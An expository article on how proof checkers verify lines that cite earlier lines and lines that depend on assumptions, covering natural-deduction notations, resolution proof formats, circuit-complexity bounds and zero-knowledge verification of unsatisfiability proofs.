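# Checking proof steps that cite earlier lines and steps that depend on assumptions

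## What a checker needs to know about a proof line

A proof checker, which can be a person or a program, decides whether every step of a given proof is correct. In formal logic, a proof is usually a list of numbered lines. Each line is either a starting point or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. If every line passes, the proof establishes its last line.

How hard a line is to check depends largely on how much of its justification is written down. Some lines cite the earlier lines they follow from, which the checker looks up. Others hold only under a temporary assumption that a later step withdraws, so the checker also has to know which assumptions are in effect at that point.

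### The four parts of a line

A line with nothing left out has four parts:

- its formula, the statement itself;
- its rule, for example "from A and A→B, infer B", where the arrow means "if … then" (logicians call this rule modus ponens, or →-elimination, →E for short);
- its premises, the earlier lines from which the step follows, which the author can name by number (a line reference);
- its assumptions, the statements that the author has supposed for part of the proof without proving them there.

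Authors often leave out parts of a proof line. W. V. Quine's 1950 textbook has a single rule for all steps that depend only on words like "and", "or" and "if", so its proofs need no rule names, as Pelletier recounts in *A History of Natural Deduction and Elementary Logic Textbooks*. By contrast, Frederic Fitch's 1952 textbook gives the rule and the premise numbers on every line. Even the formula can sometimes be left out, because →E applied to p→q and p can only give q. But the rule that leads from A to "A or B" allows any B, so a line that uses it must include the formula.

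A line's formula, rule and premises are enough to check modus ponens, but not a rule that ends a supposition. *Gentzen and Jaśkowski Natural Deduction* (Hazen and Pelletier, 2014) shows why with reasoning by cases. Given "A or B", one derives C from A, derives C again from B, and concludes C. If one looks only at the formulas, this amounts to inferring C from two copies of C. The rule for "everything" leads from "a is F" to "everything is F", which is invalid if the formulas are all one considers. Both steps are sound because of the assumptions their premises depend on. In reasoning by cases, the final C no longer depends on assuming either A or B. In the rule for "everything", the name a is arbitrary because no assumption in force mentions it.

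### One proof in three notations

Take the theorem (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r)), where the letters stand for any statements. In words: if p implies q, then if q also implies r, p implies r. The obvious argument is to suppose that p implies q, suppose that q implies r, and suppose p. Then q holds, hence r holds, and it remains to withdraw the three suppositions one at a time. In Fitch's notation this takes eight lines:

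```
1  | p→q                       assumption
   |-----
2  | | q→r                     assumption
   | |-----
3  | | | p                     assumption
   | | |---
4  | | | q                     →E 1, 3
5  | | | r                     →E 2, 4
6  | | p→r                     →I 3–5
7  | (q→r)→(p→r)               →I 2–6
8  (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r))         →I 1–7
```

Each vertical bar marks a subproof, the part of the proof that belongs to one assumption. Lines 6, 7 and 8 use →-introduction (→I), which lets the author write A→B just outside a subproof that begins with A and reaches B. This step discharges the assumption, withdrawing A and recording it in the conclusion. In line 6, p→r already follows from r, because a conditional with a true second half is true. But r rests on p, and →I removes that dependence from p→r.

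The assumptions in force at a line make up its context, which the checker can read off the bars here. There are three assumptions at line 5, two at line 6 and none at line 8. The bars also determine which earlier lines are available, since a line inside a subproof becomes unavailable once the subproof closes. Stanisław Jaśkowski, who drew full boxes where Fitch later drew bars, had a stricter rule. As Pelletier describes it, a premise of an ordinary rule like modus ponens had to be in the same box as the conclusion, so anyone using an outer line first had to copy it inwards, one box at a time. Under that rule the example needs two extra lines for p→q and one for q→r, for a total of eleven lines.

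Patrick Suppes and E. J. Lemmon did without bars. The same eight lines in their style carry a set of numbers on the left:

```
{1}      1  p→q                      assumption
{2}      2  q→r                      assumption
{3}      3  p                        assumption
{1,3}    4  q                        →E 1, 3
{1,2,3}  5  r                        →E 2, 4
{1,2}    6  p→r                      →I 3, 5
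{1}      7  (q→r)→(p→r)              →I 2, 6
{}       8  (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r))      →I 1, 7
```

The set is the line's dependency set, which contains the assumptions the formula rests on. The author works it out from the sets of the cited lines. If the set is empty, the formula is a theorem. Dependency sets give slightly different information from Fitch's bars, as line 4 shows. Three bars run past q, so three assumptions are in force there, but q rests on only two of them because no step has used q→r yet. Pelletier points out that the scope of an assumption in this style consists of the lines that depend on it, which need not be consecutive.

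Each of these lines is self-contained. Line 5 amounts to "r follows from p→q, q→r and p", which is true wherever the line appears. To check it, one reads only that line and the two lines it cites. A check limited to a line and the few lines it cites is a local check. Logicians call a statement of the form "these assumptions imply this formula" a sequent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Deduction Systems in Logic* (2021) treats the Suppes style as a way of abbreviating sequents. By that article's stipulated definition, the style is not strictly natural deduction (the family of systems built on temporary assumptions), though it feels like it in use. Pelletier's history classifies it as natural deduction, but the label matters little for checking.

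Quine's textbook puts one star beside a line for each assumption open at that point. The stars show how many assumptions are open but not which ones, so two successive subproofs at the same depth have identical stars. Pelletier notes that a reader can still tell the subproofs apart because a line with fewer stars always comes between them. But this requires looking at neighbouring lines, which a dependency set makes unnecessary.

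A full account of a line's context has to include the variables and names that the author has introduced, so a dependency set, which lists only assumptions, is not enough. Suppes, for example, let an author infer "a is F" from "something is F", where a is a made-up name for the unknown thing. The second statement doesn't follow from the first, so the new line is not a consequence of its own dependency set. Suppes accepted this, in a passage that Pelletier quotes, and guaranteed that a line follows from its dependency set only when its formula and assumptions contain no such name. Fitch instead wrote the name beside the bar of a subproof and restricted which formulas could cross that bar.

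Gerhard Gentzen's notation has no line numbers:

```
p→q [1]    p [3]
---------------- →E
       q                q→r [2]
       ------------------------ →E
                   r
               --------- →I (3)
                  p→r
           ----------------- →I (2)
              (q→r)→(p→r)
      --------------------------- →I (1)
         (p→q)→((q→r)→(p→r))
```

Premises stand directly above their conclusion, so their position replaces line references. Each assumption is at a tip of the tree with a numeral beside it, and the same numeral next to a rule marks the step that discharges that assumption. Gentzen's *Investigations into Logical Deduction* (1969, the English translation of a 1934 paper) also defines dependence by position. A formula depends on an assumption if it lies on the path down from that assumption to the step that discharges it, including the assumption itself but not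 the conclusion of that step. A checker has to trace the branches above r to find the assumptions it depends on.

The tree also has eight formulas, but only because the example uses each line once. In a tree, a formula can serve as a premise only once, and using it again requires a second copy with its whole derivation above it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a proof of ((p→q)∧(¬r→¬q))→(p→r), uses its first assumption twice, so that assumption appears at two tips of the tree. (The signs ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not".) If each line of a 21-line proof is used twice as a premise for the next, the tree contains the first line 2^20 times, a little over a million. Hazen and Pelletier warn that converting a proof from lines to a tree can make it exponentially larger.

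Proof theorists call a proof tree-like if it uses each derived line at most once, and dag-like if it may use a line several times. "Dag" stands for directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows without loops. Gentzen's general definition of a derivation covers both kinds, but he then uses only trees. He concedes that people argue in a linear order and reuse their results, but says he chose trees because they make the definitions more convenient.

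### Proofs without temporary assumptions

An older style, which goes back to Gottlob Frege and David Hilbert, uses no temporary assumptions, so the fourth part of every line is empty. A proof starts from axioms, which are true without any assumptions, and modus ponens is often the only rule. The checker then tests whether each line is an instance of an axiom or follows from two earlier lines by modus ponens. Complexity theorists call propositional systems with a fixed, finite list of axiom patterns and rules Frege systems.

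In an axiomatic system, whatever held under an assumption must appear as a longer formula that includes the assumption as an "if". Two axiom patterns are enough for the running example: A→(B→A) and (A→(B→C))→((A→B)→(A→C)). One proof from these takes fifteen lines, compared with eight in Fitch's notation, and its longest line contains 22 occurrences of p, q and r, compared with six in the theorem. Gentzen had seen that this happens because the same formula keeps recurring as part of other formulas in axiomatic systems.

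The logician Alonzo Church preferred the axiomatic style for some purposes. Hazen and Pelletier quote his 1956 remark that →I as a basic rule has "a less elementary character than is otherwise usual". That is a fair complaint for a checker, because modus ponens relates three formulas, while →I relates a formula to a whole stretch of proof.

### Where the notations came from

In a 1926 seminar, Jan Łukasiewicz observed that mathematicians do not argue from logical axioms but make suppositions and see where they lead, and he wanted a logical system that did the same. Jaśkowski had one by 1927, which used boxes. When he published it in 1934, he put the boxes in a footnote and used a bookkeeping method of numerals in the main text. He wanted a system fit for practical mathematical proofs, and complained that the axiomatic systems were so burdensome that their own authors avoided them. Gentzen,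 who published independently the same year, wanted a formalism as close as possible to actual reasoning. By Hazen and Pelletier's account, though, he cared more about proving mathematics consistent, and trees are easier to transform and reason about. Fitch, in 1952, wanted to make complicated proofs simpler to carry out. Suppes, in 1957, chose rules that seemed to him close to ordinary informal reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Deduction Systems in Logic*. Lemmon took up the method in a 1965 textbook and credited the rules to Gentzen. Making proofs easy to check was not among these aims, so it is no surprise that the notations differ in how much they leave the checker to reconstruct.

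### How to measure the cost of a check

A computer can check a proof in any of these notations in polynomial time, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than some fixed power of the proof's length. The usual boundary between feasible and infeasible problems therefore doesn't distinguish the notations. Complexity theory has finer classes, several of which are defined using circuits.

A circuit here is a network of gates, each of which computes AND, OR or NOT of its input bits. The circuit's size is the number of gates, which measures the total work. Its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output, which measures how much must happen in sequence. Gates that don't feed one another can all work at once, but each gate has to wait for its inputs, so with enough hardware the running time is the depth. Suppose a million checks have each returned yes or no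 and the question is whether all said yes. Combining the answers takes 20 levels of two-input gates, because each level halves the number of values left, but it takes only one level if a single AND gate can have a million inputs.

AC0 is the class of problems that polynomial-size, fixed-depth circuits can solve using AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. One example is checking, character by character, that two copies of a contract are identical. The circuit makes all the comparisons at the same time and combines the results with one large AND, so a contract twice as long needs no more depth.

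TC0 also allows counting gates, which switch on when at least a given number of their inputs are on. Deciding whether a motion has won a majority is a TC0 task.

In NC1, every gate has at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels. The standard example is evaluating a nested condition, such as the eligibility rule "(resident or employed) and not (under 18 or already enrolled)", from an applicant's yes-or-no answers. Logarithmic depth is enough even when the nesting is very deep, though this is not obvious.

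Logarithmic space (L) limits memory instead of depth. The machine can reread its input any number of times, but its working memory can hold only a fixed number of positions in that input. This is enough to follow a chain of forwarding addresses. Each address leads to exactly one other, so the machine only has to remember the current address and perhaps a count of steps to detect a loop.

NL is the nondeterministic version of L. The machine may guess, and the answer is yes if some run of guesses succeeds. The standard problem is whether one can drive from one address to another through one-way streets, where each corner may have several exits. A circuit can solve this by doubling. It first works out which corners can be reached from which others within one block, then within two, four, eight and so on. The circuit has logarithmic depth if its gates may have many inputs.

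P-complete problems are the hardest in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. One example is finding the value of the last cell in a spreadsheet of yes-or-no cells, each computed from one or two earlier cells. This task resembles the eligibility rule, except that many later cells can use the same cell, which seems to be what makes it harder. Any polynomial-time problem can be translated into such a spreadsheet, so a very shallow circuit for this task would give shallow circuits for all of them. Most researchers believe no such circuit exists.

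The classes sit inside one another:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

(From NC1 onwards this assumes that one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths.) Only the first inclusion is known to be strict. A theorem from the early 1980s shows that AC0 circuits cannot tell whether the number of ones in their input is odd or even, which is easy with counting gates. Nobody has proved that any of the other inclusions is strict, or even ruled out that fixed-depth circuits with counting gates (TC0) can do everything that polynomial time (P) can. It is therefore possible to prove that some checks lie outside AC0, but the claim that a P-complete check is harder to parallelize than one in TC0 is widely believed and still unproved.

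## Checking a step that cites earlier lines

When a line cites earlier lines as premises, the checker finds those lines, confirms that they come earlier in the proof, and compares the formulas with the rule. Suppose line 40 reads "q, →E 12, 31". The checker confirms that 12 and 31 are both below 40. If line 31 is p, then line 12 must be p→q, character for character. The checker doesn't need to know why the author wanted q. It also doesn't need to know whether lines 12 and 31 are correct, because those lines are checked separately.

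### A resolution proof, record by record

The largest proofs of this kind come from SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a propositional formula. The formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins literals with "or" (∨). A literal is a variable or its negation. If no values satisfy all the clauses at once, a solver can prove this by resolution, a rule that takes one clause containing q and another containing ¬q and infers the clause made up of all their other literals. A resolution refutation ends with the empty clause, which has no literals and so is false whatever the values.

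Van Gelder's *Producing and Verifying Extremely Large Propositional Refutations* describes a format called %RES that leaves nothing for the checker to reconstruct. Each record holds its own number, the literal q to resolve on, the numbers of the two premises, and the full derived clause. The first premise must contain ¬q, the second must contain q, and the derived clause must contain exactly the premises' other literals.

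Four clauses on two variables give a small example:

```
1  x ∨ y        given
2  x ∨ ¬y       given
3  ¬x ∨ y       given
4  ¬x ∨ ¬y      given
5  x            on y, from 2 and 1
6  ¬x           on y, from 4 and 3
7  (empty)      on x, from 6 and 5
```

For record 5, the checker confirms that 2 and 1 are below 5, finds ¬y in clause 2 and y in clause 1, and strikes both out. Each clause is left with x, which matches the record, so the record passes. For record 6, clause 4 contains ¬y and clause 3 contains y, and striking them out leaves ¬x in each. For record 7, clause 6 contains ¬x and clause 5 contains x, and striking them out leaves nothing, which also matches the record. With x as variable 1 and y as variable 2, the file stores record 5 as the seven integers 5 2 2 1 1 1 1. The last three are the clause's length, its one literal, and the length again. Repeating the length lets a program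 skip over records in either direction.

### Why it is enough to check each line

If every record passes its check, the whole proof is correct, even though no single check covers all of it. To show this, take any values that make all the given clauses true, and suppose that every line before line n is true under them. If line n is a given clause, it is true by the choice of values. Otherwise its premises have lower numbers, so they are true. Write them as C∨¬q and D∨q, so that line n is C∨D. If q is true, C must be true, and if q is false, D must be true. Either way line n is true, and by induction so is every line. But the proof contains the empty clause, which is never true, so no values can make all the given clauses true.

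The same induction works for modus ponens, or for any other rule that preserves truth. It relies on the order test because the induction must cover the premises before it reaches line n. It also assumes that all lines have the same hypotheses, so that the same choice of values applies to both premises and the conclusion. Resolution refutations and Frege systems meet this condition, but Fitch's proofs in general do not. In the eight-line example, line 3 states p, which holds only under the assumption p. A later line outside the subproof could cite line 3 and pass the lookup even though p is not a theorem, so the checker must also test whether line 3 is still available.

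### Errors that the lookup catches

Without the order test, a proof can go round in a circle. This one "proves" an arbitrary statement p:

```
1  p→p     theorem
2  p       →E 1, 2
```

The formulas fit modus ponens, and the only fault is that line 2 cites itself. Loops can also be longer, as when line 8 cites line 9 and line 9 cites line 8. Every loop contains at least one citation of a line with an equal or higher number, so the checker can rule out loops by confirming that each cited line has a lower number than the line citing it. If a format allowed forward citations as long as they formed no loop, the checker would have to search for paths through the network of citations. That is an NL problem, like finding a route through one-way streets.

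A wrong index usually makes the comparison fail. If record 5 cited clause 3 instead of clause 2, the checker would look for ¬y in ¬x∨y and not find it. If the wrong index happens to point to a line that also fits the rule, the step is still valid. Because every record states its clause, the checker can identify the faulty record. With a format that omits the clauses, the error may appear only many steps later.

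Comparing the clauses also prevents the tempting mistake of resolving clauses 1 and 4 on both variables at once and deriving the empty clause. Resolving them on y gives x∨¬x, which is always true and therefore useless. The two clauses don't contradict each other, since setting x to true and y to false satisfies both.

In first-order logic, which can describe individuals and their relations, a step can also contain a wrong substitution. Replacing x with a in "x is not a parent of y, or x is an ancestor of y" gives "a is not a parent of y, or a is an ancestor of y". If the author replaces only the first x, the result means that whenever a is a parent of y, everybody is an ancestor of y. Presentations of resolution usually include the substitution in the resolution step. Van Gelder proposes recording it separately, so that a later line cites the record by number along with the clause it applies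 to. The checker then reads the old and new clauses in parallel and confirms that every x has become a and nothing else has changed.

### A checker small enough to trust

Van Gelder wants proof formats that a program can check in deterministic logarithmic space, using only a fixed number of registers that each hold one position in the proof. Explicit resolution proofs meet this standard because the program can check each record separately. It needs one register for its place in the current record, one for its place in each premise, and a few more for the literals it is comparing. It doesn't have to store any clauses because it can reread them. For the largest proof he tested, 41 bits per register are enough to address any byte.

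Van Gelder sets so strict a standard because somebody has to check the checker. If that takes another complicated program, that program needs checking too, so the last program in the line must be simple enough for people to verify by reading it. Several groups could then write checkers for the same format independently and inspect one another's work. As evidence that the worry is real, he notes that Harald Ruess and Natarajan Shankar had found essentially the same bug in many decision procedures, which had all inherited it from one 1984 paper. He also found that tracecheck, a checker for a more compact format, accepted certain proofs with a clause's literals in one order and rejected them in another. Its developers had apparently used it for years without noticing, perhaps because their own solvers never produced such proofs.

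Van Gelder claims that, in practice, any format people seriously propose will have easy checkers if it meets the standard, though he concedes that a program using only logarithmic space could be extremely complicated. His claim seems right for resolution, where he calls writing the program an undergraduate exercise.

### Local does not mean nearby

The checker reads only three clauses per record, but the premises can be anywhere earlier in the file. The last record of a long proof may cite the first given clause, so a local check needs random access, the ability to jump to any line by its number.

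In Van Gelder's tests, his program checker3 verified explicit proofs of up to 1,611 gigabytes. The largest took 166 minutes of processor time but six days by the clock, because the proof was on a networked disk. A 163-gigabyte proof took 17 minutes of processor time and 5.3 hours by the clock, and the processor spent most of the difference waiting for data. When a proof fitted in memory, the processor was busy nearly all the time. Jumping around in the file caused only part of the waiting. Reading a file of 10 to 100 gigabytes from start to finish took about 1.5 minutes per gigabyte, and most checks took between 1.5 and 10 minutes per gigabyte.

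The tests are good evidence that checking time grows in proportion to proof length, at about six seconds per gigabyte or slightly less. They are weaker evidence of how long proofs have to be. For the 1,611-gigabyte proof, the solver ran for under ten minutes, and a prototype converter then expanded its brief log into explicit records. A better converter, given a more informative log of the same run, produced 27 gigabytes.

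### The check as a circuit

Modus ponens can be checked within a tighter bound than logarithmic space. The literature doesn't seem to contain a circuit bound for this check, but one follows easily from standard facts. We assume that each line begins with its number, that a marker separates the lines, and that every conditional has its own brackets, as in (p→q).

To find a cited line, the circuit compares the cited number with every line number at once. Markers give the positions where each formula starts and ends, and the circuit subtracts these positions to get the formula's length. Suppose a line states B, of length b, and cites two lines, A of length a and another that should be (A→B). The second cited formula must have length a + b + 3, to make room for the arrow and two brackets. Characters 2 to a + 1 must be A, character a + 2 must be the arrow, and the next b characters must be B.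 If A is (p→q) and B is r, the second cited formula has 5 + 1 + 3 = 9 characters, with the main arrow in seventh place and r in eighth. Fixed-depth circuits can add and compare numbers and match strings for all lines at once, and one large AND gate combines the results, so the check is in AC0.

But it treats formulas only as strings, so it would accept the inference of "→)" from "p" and "(p→→))". The checker must therefore also confirm that the formulas are well formed. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives the two standard conditions for balanced brackets: no initial stretch may contain more closing than opening brackets, and the totals must be equal. Counting gates can test both conditions at every position at once and also give the nesting depth of each character. Comparisons can then check that each pair of brackets has exactly one arrow of its own and that neighbouring symbols are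 allowed next to each other. The complete check is therefore in TC0.

In general, the counting is unavoidable. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) proves that AC0 circuits cannot recognize balanced brackets, even brackets of a single type. A short argument shows that they cannot recognize formulas either. Take a string of n bits, with n even. Replace each 1 by "(p→(p→" and each 0 by "(¬¬¬p→", then add a p and 3n/2 closing brackets. Each 1 opens two brackets and each 0 opens one, so the result is a formula exactly when half the bits are ones, which AC0 circuits cannot decide.

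There are ways to reduce the counting. If A and (A→B) are well formed, B must be too, so only the starting lines of a modus ponens proof need the bracket test. If nesting has a fixed maximum depth, AC0 is enough to match the brackets, according to *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023). Clauses have no brackets, so checking a resolution proof with marked record boundaries stays in AC0.

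The nearest published statement is more general. Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2012), in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth*, observe that for every proof system with a polynomial-time check, there is another that simulates it efficiently and whose check is in AC0. The new proof is the original checking computation, written out step by step. Successive states of the machine differ in only a few characters, so a circuit can compare them all in parallel. Longer proofs can therefore always make checking easier, but this doesn't settle how hard modus ponens is to check in its usual notation.

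For resolution, complexity theorists write the check as a propositional formula. *The Proof Analysis Problem for Constant-Depth Frege* (Arteche, de Rezende and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula Ref_s(φ), which states that φ has a resolution refutation of length s. Finding such a refutation is much harder than checking one. The paper cites a 2019 theorem of Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller that, unless P = NP, no algorithm finds resolution refutations in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one.

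A circuit of fixed depth can still be enormous. Its wiring can't depend on the proof, so it must connect every line to every earlier line that it might cite. A proof with a million lines and two citations per line requires about a trillion possible connections, while a computer with random access needs two million lookups.

### Checking a proof without seeing it

Fixed wiring is a practical problem in zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement has a proof while revealing almost nothing else. A company might want to keep a refutation hidden because it can expose how the company's solver searches or how a product works. The protocol has to perform the same operations for every proof of a given size, since any difference would reveal something about the proof. In particular, the verifier must not learn which lines a step cites.

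ZKUNSAT, which Ning Luo and colleagues published in 2022, does this for resolution. The prover commits to every clause, which fixes the contents without disclosing them, and puts the commitments in a numbered memory. ZKUNSAT represents each clause as a polynomial with one root per literal. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (2026) explains how a resolution step then becomes two equations between products of polynomials, which the prover and verifier can test at a random point.

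To fetch a premise, the prover reads the memory at a secret index. The verifier knows only that this index must be lower than the number of the line being checked, and the protocol flags any other read as cheating. The verifier can therefore confirm that the cited line comes earlier without seeing its number. The protocol avoids a trillion connections by logging every read. At intervals it sorts the log by index, which groups reads of the same clause, and checks that they match the memory.

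Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, estimate from the software that each log entry takes 2I + 133 + 6d blocks of 16 bytes during a check, where I is the number of bits in an index and d is the length of the longest clause in the proof. With 22-bit indices and a longest clause of 100 literals, each read takes about 12 kilobytes, even if the fetched clause has a single literal.

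Karthikeyan and colleagues ran ZKUNSAT on 510 proofs for benchmarks from a 2002 solver competition, with 32 gigabytes of memory for each process. It verified 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290, mainly because solvers often justify one line by a chain of resolutions. ZKUNSAT had to split each chain into single steps, with a memory slot for every intermediate clause. Keeping the chains whole would save memory but reveal their lengths, so they made every chain the same length by cutting up long chains and padding short ones with steps that change nothing. A chain of 16 steps then takes 18 reads, compared with 48 for 16 separate steps. This raised the number of verified proofs to 357. With chains of 32 steps, the number fell to 339 because the padding pushed 50 proofs past the time limit.

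*Towards Practical Zero-Knowledge Proof for PSPACE* (2025) extends the method to formulas with "for all" and "there exists". Karthikeyan and colleagues report that grouping clauses of similar length improves running time by about 50 percent, but this reveals something about how the lengths are distributed.

ZKUNSAT keeps the formula public, and hiding it too would make the check worthless. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* points out that a dishonest prover could add the clauses x and ¬x to a satisfiable formula and refute it in one step. Every record would pass, since the lookup tests only whether the conclusion follows from the given clauses. The paper proposes publishing the property and hiding only the system that is supposed to have it. The prover must then also show that the hidden clauses are satisfiable on their own, and that they share no variables with the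 public ones except the system's inputs and outputs.

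## Checking that a cited line is still in scope

A proof can pass every lookup and still be wrong. These three lines "prove" an arbitrary statement p:

```
1  | p        assumption
   |---
2  p→p        →I 1–1
3  p          →E 2, 1
```

Line 2 is correct because it closes a subproof that begins and ends with p. Line 3 also passes the lookup, because lines 1 and 2 both come earlier and fit modus ponens, but it cites line 1 from outside the subproof in which p is assumed.

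### Which lines are available

Bonet and Buss, in *On the Deduction Rule and the Number of Proof Lines*, define availability exactly. They work with nested deduction Frege systems, which add temporary assumptions to axioms and modus ponens. Each line has a context, written as a sequence of assumptions with the oldest first. A line can do one of four things:

- state an axiom, which leaves the context as it was;
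- open an assumption, which goes at the end of the context;
- close the newest assumption B, which turns the previous line A into B→A;
- apply modus ponens to two available lines, which again leaves the context as it was.

Line j is available at line i if j comes before i and the context of every line between them begins with the whole context of line j. The definition doesn't have to mention the context of line i, because a modus ponens line has the same context as the line before it.

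In the eight-line example, the three assumptions are on lines 1, 2 and 3, so those numbers can stand for them:

```
line       1    2     3      4      5      6     7    8
context    1    1,2   1,2,3  1,2,3  1,2,3  1,2   1    none
```

Line 5 cites lines 2 and 4. Line 2 has the context 1,2, and lines 3 and 4 both have contexts that begin with 1,2, so line 2 is available. No lines come between lines 4 and 5, so line 4 is available too. Line 4 is no longer available after line 6, because line 4 has the context 1,2,3 and line 6 has only 1,2. At that point, the available lines are 1, 2 and 6. After line 8, only line 8 is available.

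With this condition, the induction for line-by-line checking no longer has to assume that all lines have the same hypotheses. Line j means that its formula follows from the assumptions in its context. If the context of line i includes all those assumptions, the formula follows there too, because extra assumptions never invalidate a conclusion. Both premises of a modus ponens step at line i therefore hold in the context of line i, and so does the conclusion.

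In a footnote, Bonet and Buss mention a more permissive definition, which compares only the contexts of lines j and i and ignores the lines between them. A proof that assumes p, closes the subproof and later assumes p again could then cite lines from the first subproof in the second. This is sound because those lines follow from p in either place. Bonet and Buss call this definition less elegant. It also takes more work to check, because the checker must compare the assumptions as formulas, while under the main definition it only has to track where subproofs open and close.

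### Keeping a stack of open subproofs

A checker that reads the proof in order can keep a stack, which is a list where items are added and removed only at the top. When a subproof opens, the checker adds the number of its first line to the stack, and when the subproof closes, it removes that number. For each line, it also records the number then on top of the stack, or 0 if the stack is empty. A cited line is available if its recorded number is 0 or is still on the stack.

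In the faulty proof, line 1 opens subproof 1 and has home 1. Line 2 closes that subproof and has home 0. When line 3 cites line 1, subproof 1 is no longer on the stack, so the checker rejects the step. In the eight-line example, the homes are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and both modus ponens steps pass.

The checker can keep an on/off flag for each subproof instead of searching the stack. Each citation then takes two lookups, one to find the subproof the cited line belongs to and one to read that subproof's flag, so the total time grows in proportion to the number of lines and citations. The checker can also use the stack to catch two other errors. If a closing mark comes when the stack is empty, there is no subproof to close. If the stack isn't empty at the end of the proof, the last line still depends on assumptions and is not yet a theorem.

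### Counting depth

The other method uses each line's depth instead of a stack. A line's depth is the number of subproofs opened so far minus the number closed. In the eight-line example, the depths are 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A cited line is available if the depth never falls below that line's depth between it and the line that cites it. In the faulty proof, the depths are 1, 0 and 0. Line 3 cites line 1, which has depth 1, but the depth falls to 0 at line 2, so the step fails.

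For Bonet and Buss's systems, this test matches their definition exactly. The systems add and remove assumptions only at the end of the context, one at a time, so the first two assumptions stay in place as long as the depth doesn't fall below two.

It is tempting to compare only the depths of the two lines involved, but that would let this proof through:

```
1  | p        assumption     depth 1
   |---
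2  p→p        →I 1–1         depth 0
3  | q        assumption     depth 1
   |---
4  | p        repeats 1      depth 1
5  q→p        →I 3–4         depth 0
```

Lines 1 and 4 have the same depth but belong to different subproofs. The result, that any statement q implies any statement p, is absurd. The error can be detected from line 2, whose depth of 0 shows that line 1's subproof had already ended.

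Proof by cases removes even that clue. In Fitch's notation the subproof for the second case can follow directly after the subproof for the first:

```
1  | p∨q         assumption            depth 1
   |-----
2  | | p         assumption            depth 2
   | |---
   |
3  | | q         assumption            depth 2
   | |---
4  | | p         repeats 2             depth 2
5  | p           cases 1, 2–2, 3–4     depth 1
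6  (p∨q)→p       →I 1–5                depth 0
```

The conclusion is false when p is false and q is true. The mistake is in line 4, which uses p from the first case in the second. The depth test accepts the citation because the depth stays at 2 from line 2 to line 4. On paper, a break in the inner bar shows where one subproof ends and the next begins, but a list of depths doesn't record that break.

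The remedy is a start mark on the first line of every subproof. A cited line is then in scope if no line after it, up to and including the citing line, has a smaller depth than the cited line or has the same depth and a start mark. Line 3 has depth 2 and a start mark, so line 2 is unavailable from line 3 on.

Some notations don't need a separate mark for the start of a subproof. In Bonet and Buss's systems, closing an assumption also adds a conditional one level further out, so a line of smaller depth always separates two subproofs. To argue by cases there, one proves p→r, then q→r, and combines the two outside the subproofs. Quine's stars don't need the mark for the same reason. In Carnap, a program that checks students' proofs, the word "assumption" already marks the start, because an assumption may appear only on the first line of a subproof, according to Carnap's *Natural deduction in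 the original forall x systems*. This would not work for Fitch's subproofs that introduce a name and assume nothing.

### The cost as a circuit

Two circuit bounds for availability follow from these tests, though neither seems to be in the literature. The first is for proofs that contain only opening and closing marks, not written depths. Counting gates compute the depth at every position, as they do for the brackets in a formula. For each citation, the circuit compares the depth of the cited line with the depth at every position between it and the citing line, and an AND gate combines the results. This takes a fixed number of layers, so the test is in TC0. The test needs no start marks, because the depth drops just after the closing mark between two adjacent subproofs.

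The counting is necessary in general. We can turn any string of n bits, with n even, into a proof outline. The outline first opens n/2 nested subproofs, and line j is the last of their assumptions. It then has one line for each bit, which opens another subproof only if the bit is 1. After these lines, it closes n/2 subproofs and cites line j. The depth at the end equals the number of ones, while line j has depth n/2, so line j is available exactly when at least half the bits are ones. *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* lists this majority question among the problems outside AC0.

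The second bound is for proofs in which every line states its depth and start marks show where subproofs begin. Write d(k) for the depth on line k. Line j is available at line i if j < i and

for every k with j < k ≤ i: d(k) ≥ d(j), and if d(k) = d(j) then line k has no start mark.

This test is in AC0 because the comparisons need no counting gates and "for every k" becomes a single large AND gate. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* gives the general result: when a very simple procedure generates the circuits, AC0 contains exactly what one can define in first-order logic by quantifying over positions and reading the bits of numbers. The condition above is almost such a definition.

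An author could write down false depths, so the checker compares each line's depth with that of the line before it. The depth may rise only on a line with a start mark, and only by one. The first line must have depth 0, or depth 1 with a start mark. The checker can therefore verify each depth without recounting from the start of the proof. Storing the depths takes little space, since 20 bits per line are enough for a proof with a million lines.

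Bare marks don't always require counting. If the nesting has a fixed maximum depth, AC0 circuits are enough, as they are for brackets in formulas. Krebs, Lange and Ludwig find in *Visibly Counter Languages and Constant Depth Circuits* that regular patterns are also easy at any depth, such as a run of openings followed by an equal run of closings, repeated any number of times. A circuit can find the depth in this pattern from the distance to the last turning point. But if each step up may be either a single opening or the sequence "open, close, open", the depth no longer rises at a fixed rate, and deciding whether the closings balance the openings becomes as hard as deciding whether a string has equally many zeros and ones.

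One type of bracket has been enough so far, because a line's availability doesn't depend on what a subproof assumes. Several types are needed when each closing mark must also match the particular assumption it closes. Barrington and Corbett (1989), in *On the Relative Complexity of Some Languages in NC*, show that checking balanced brackets of two types is also in TC0. Once the circuit has computed the depths, it can pair every closing bracket with the nearest earlier opening bracket at the same level and check that the types match in all the pairs at the same time.

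Nested scope can be checked in parallel, even though the stack method goes through the lines in order. The depth at a line is a sum of changes, and the parts of a sum can be added in any order. Suppose a thousand processors share a proof of a million lines. Each takes a thousand consecutive lines and computes the net change in depth over that stretch and the lowest depth reached, relative to the depth at the start. Adding up the net changes gives the starting depth of every stretch, and the lowest depths then show which stretches a citation can safely cross.

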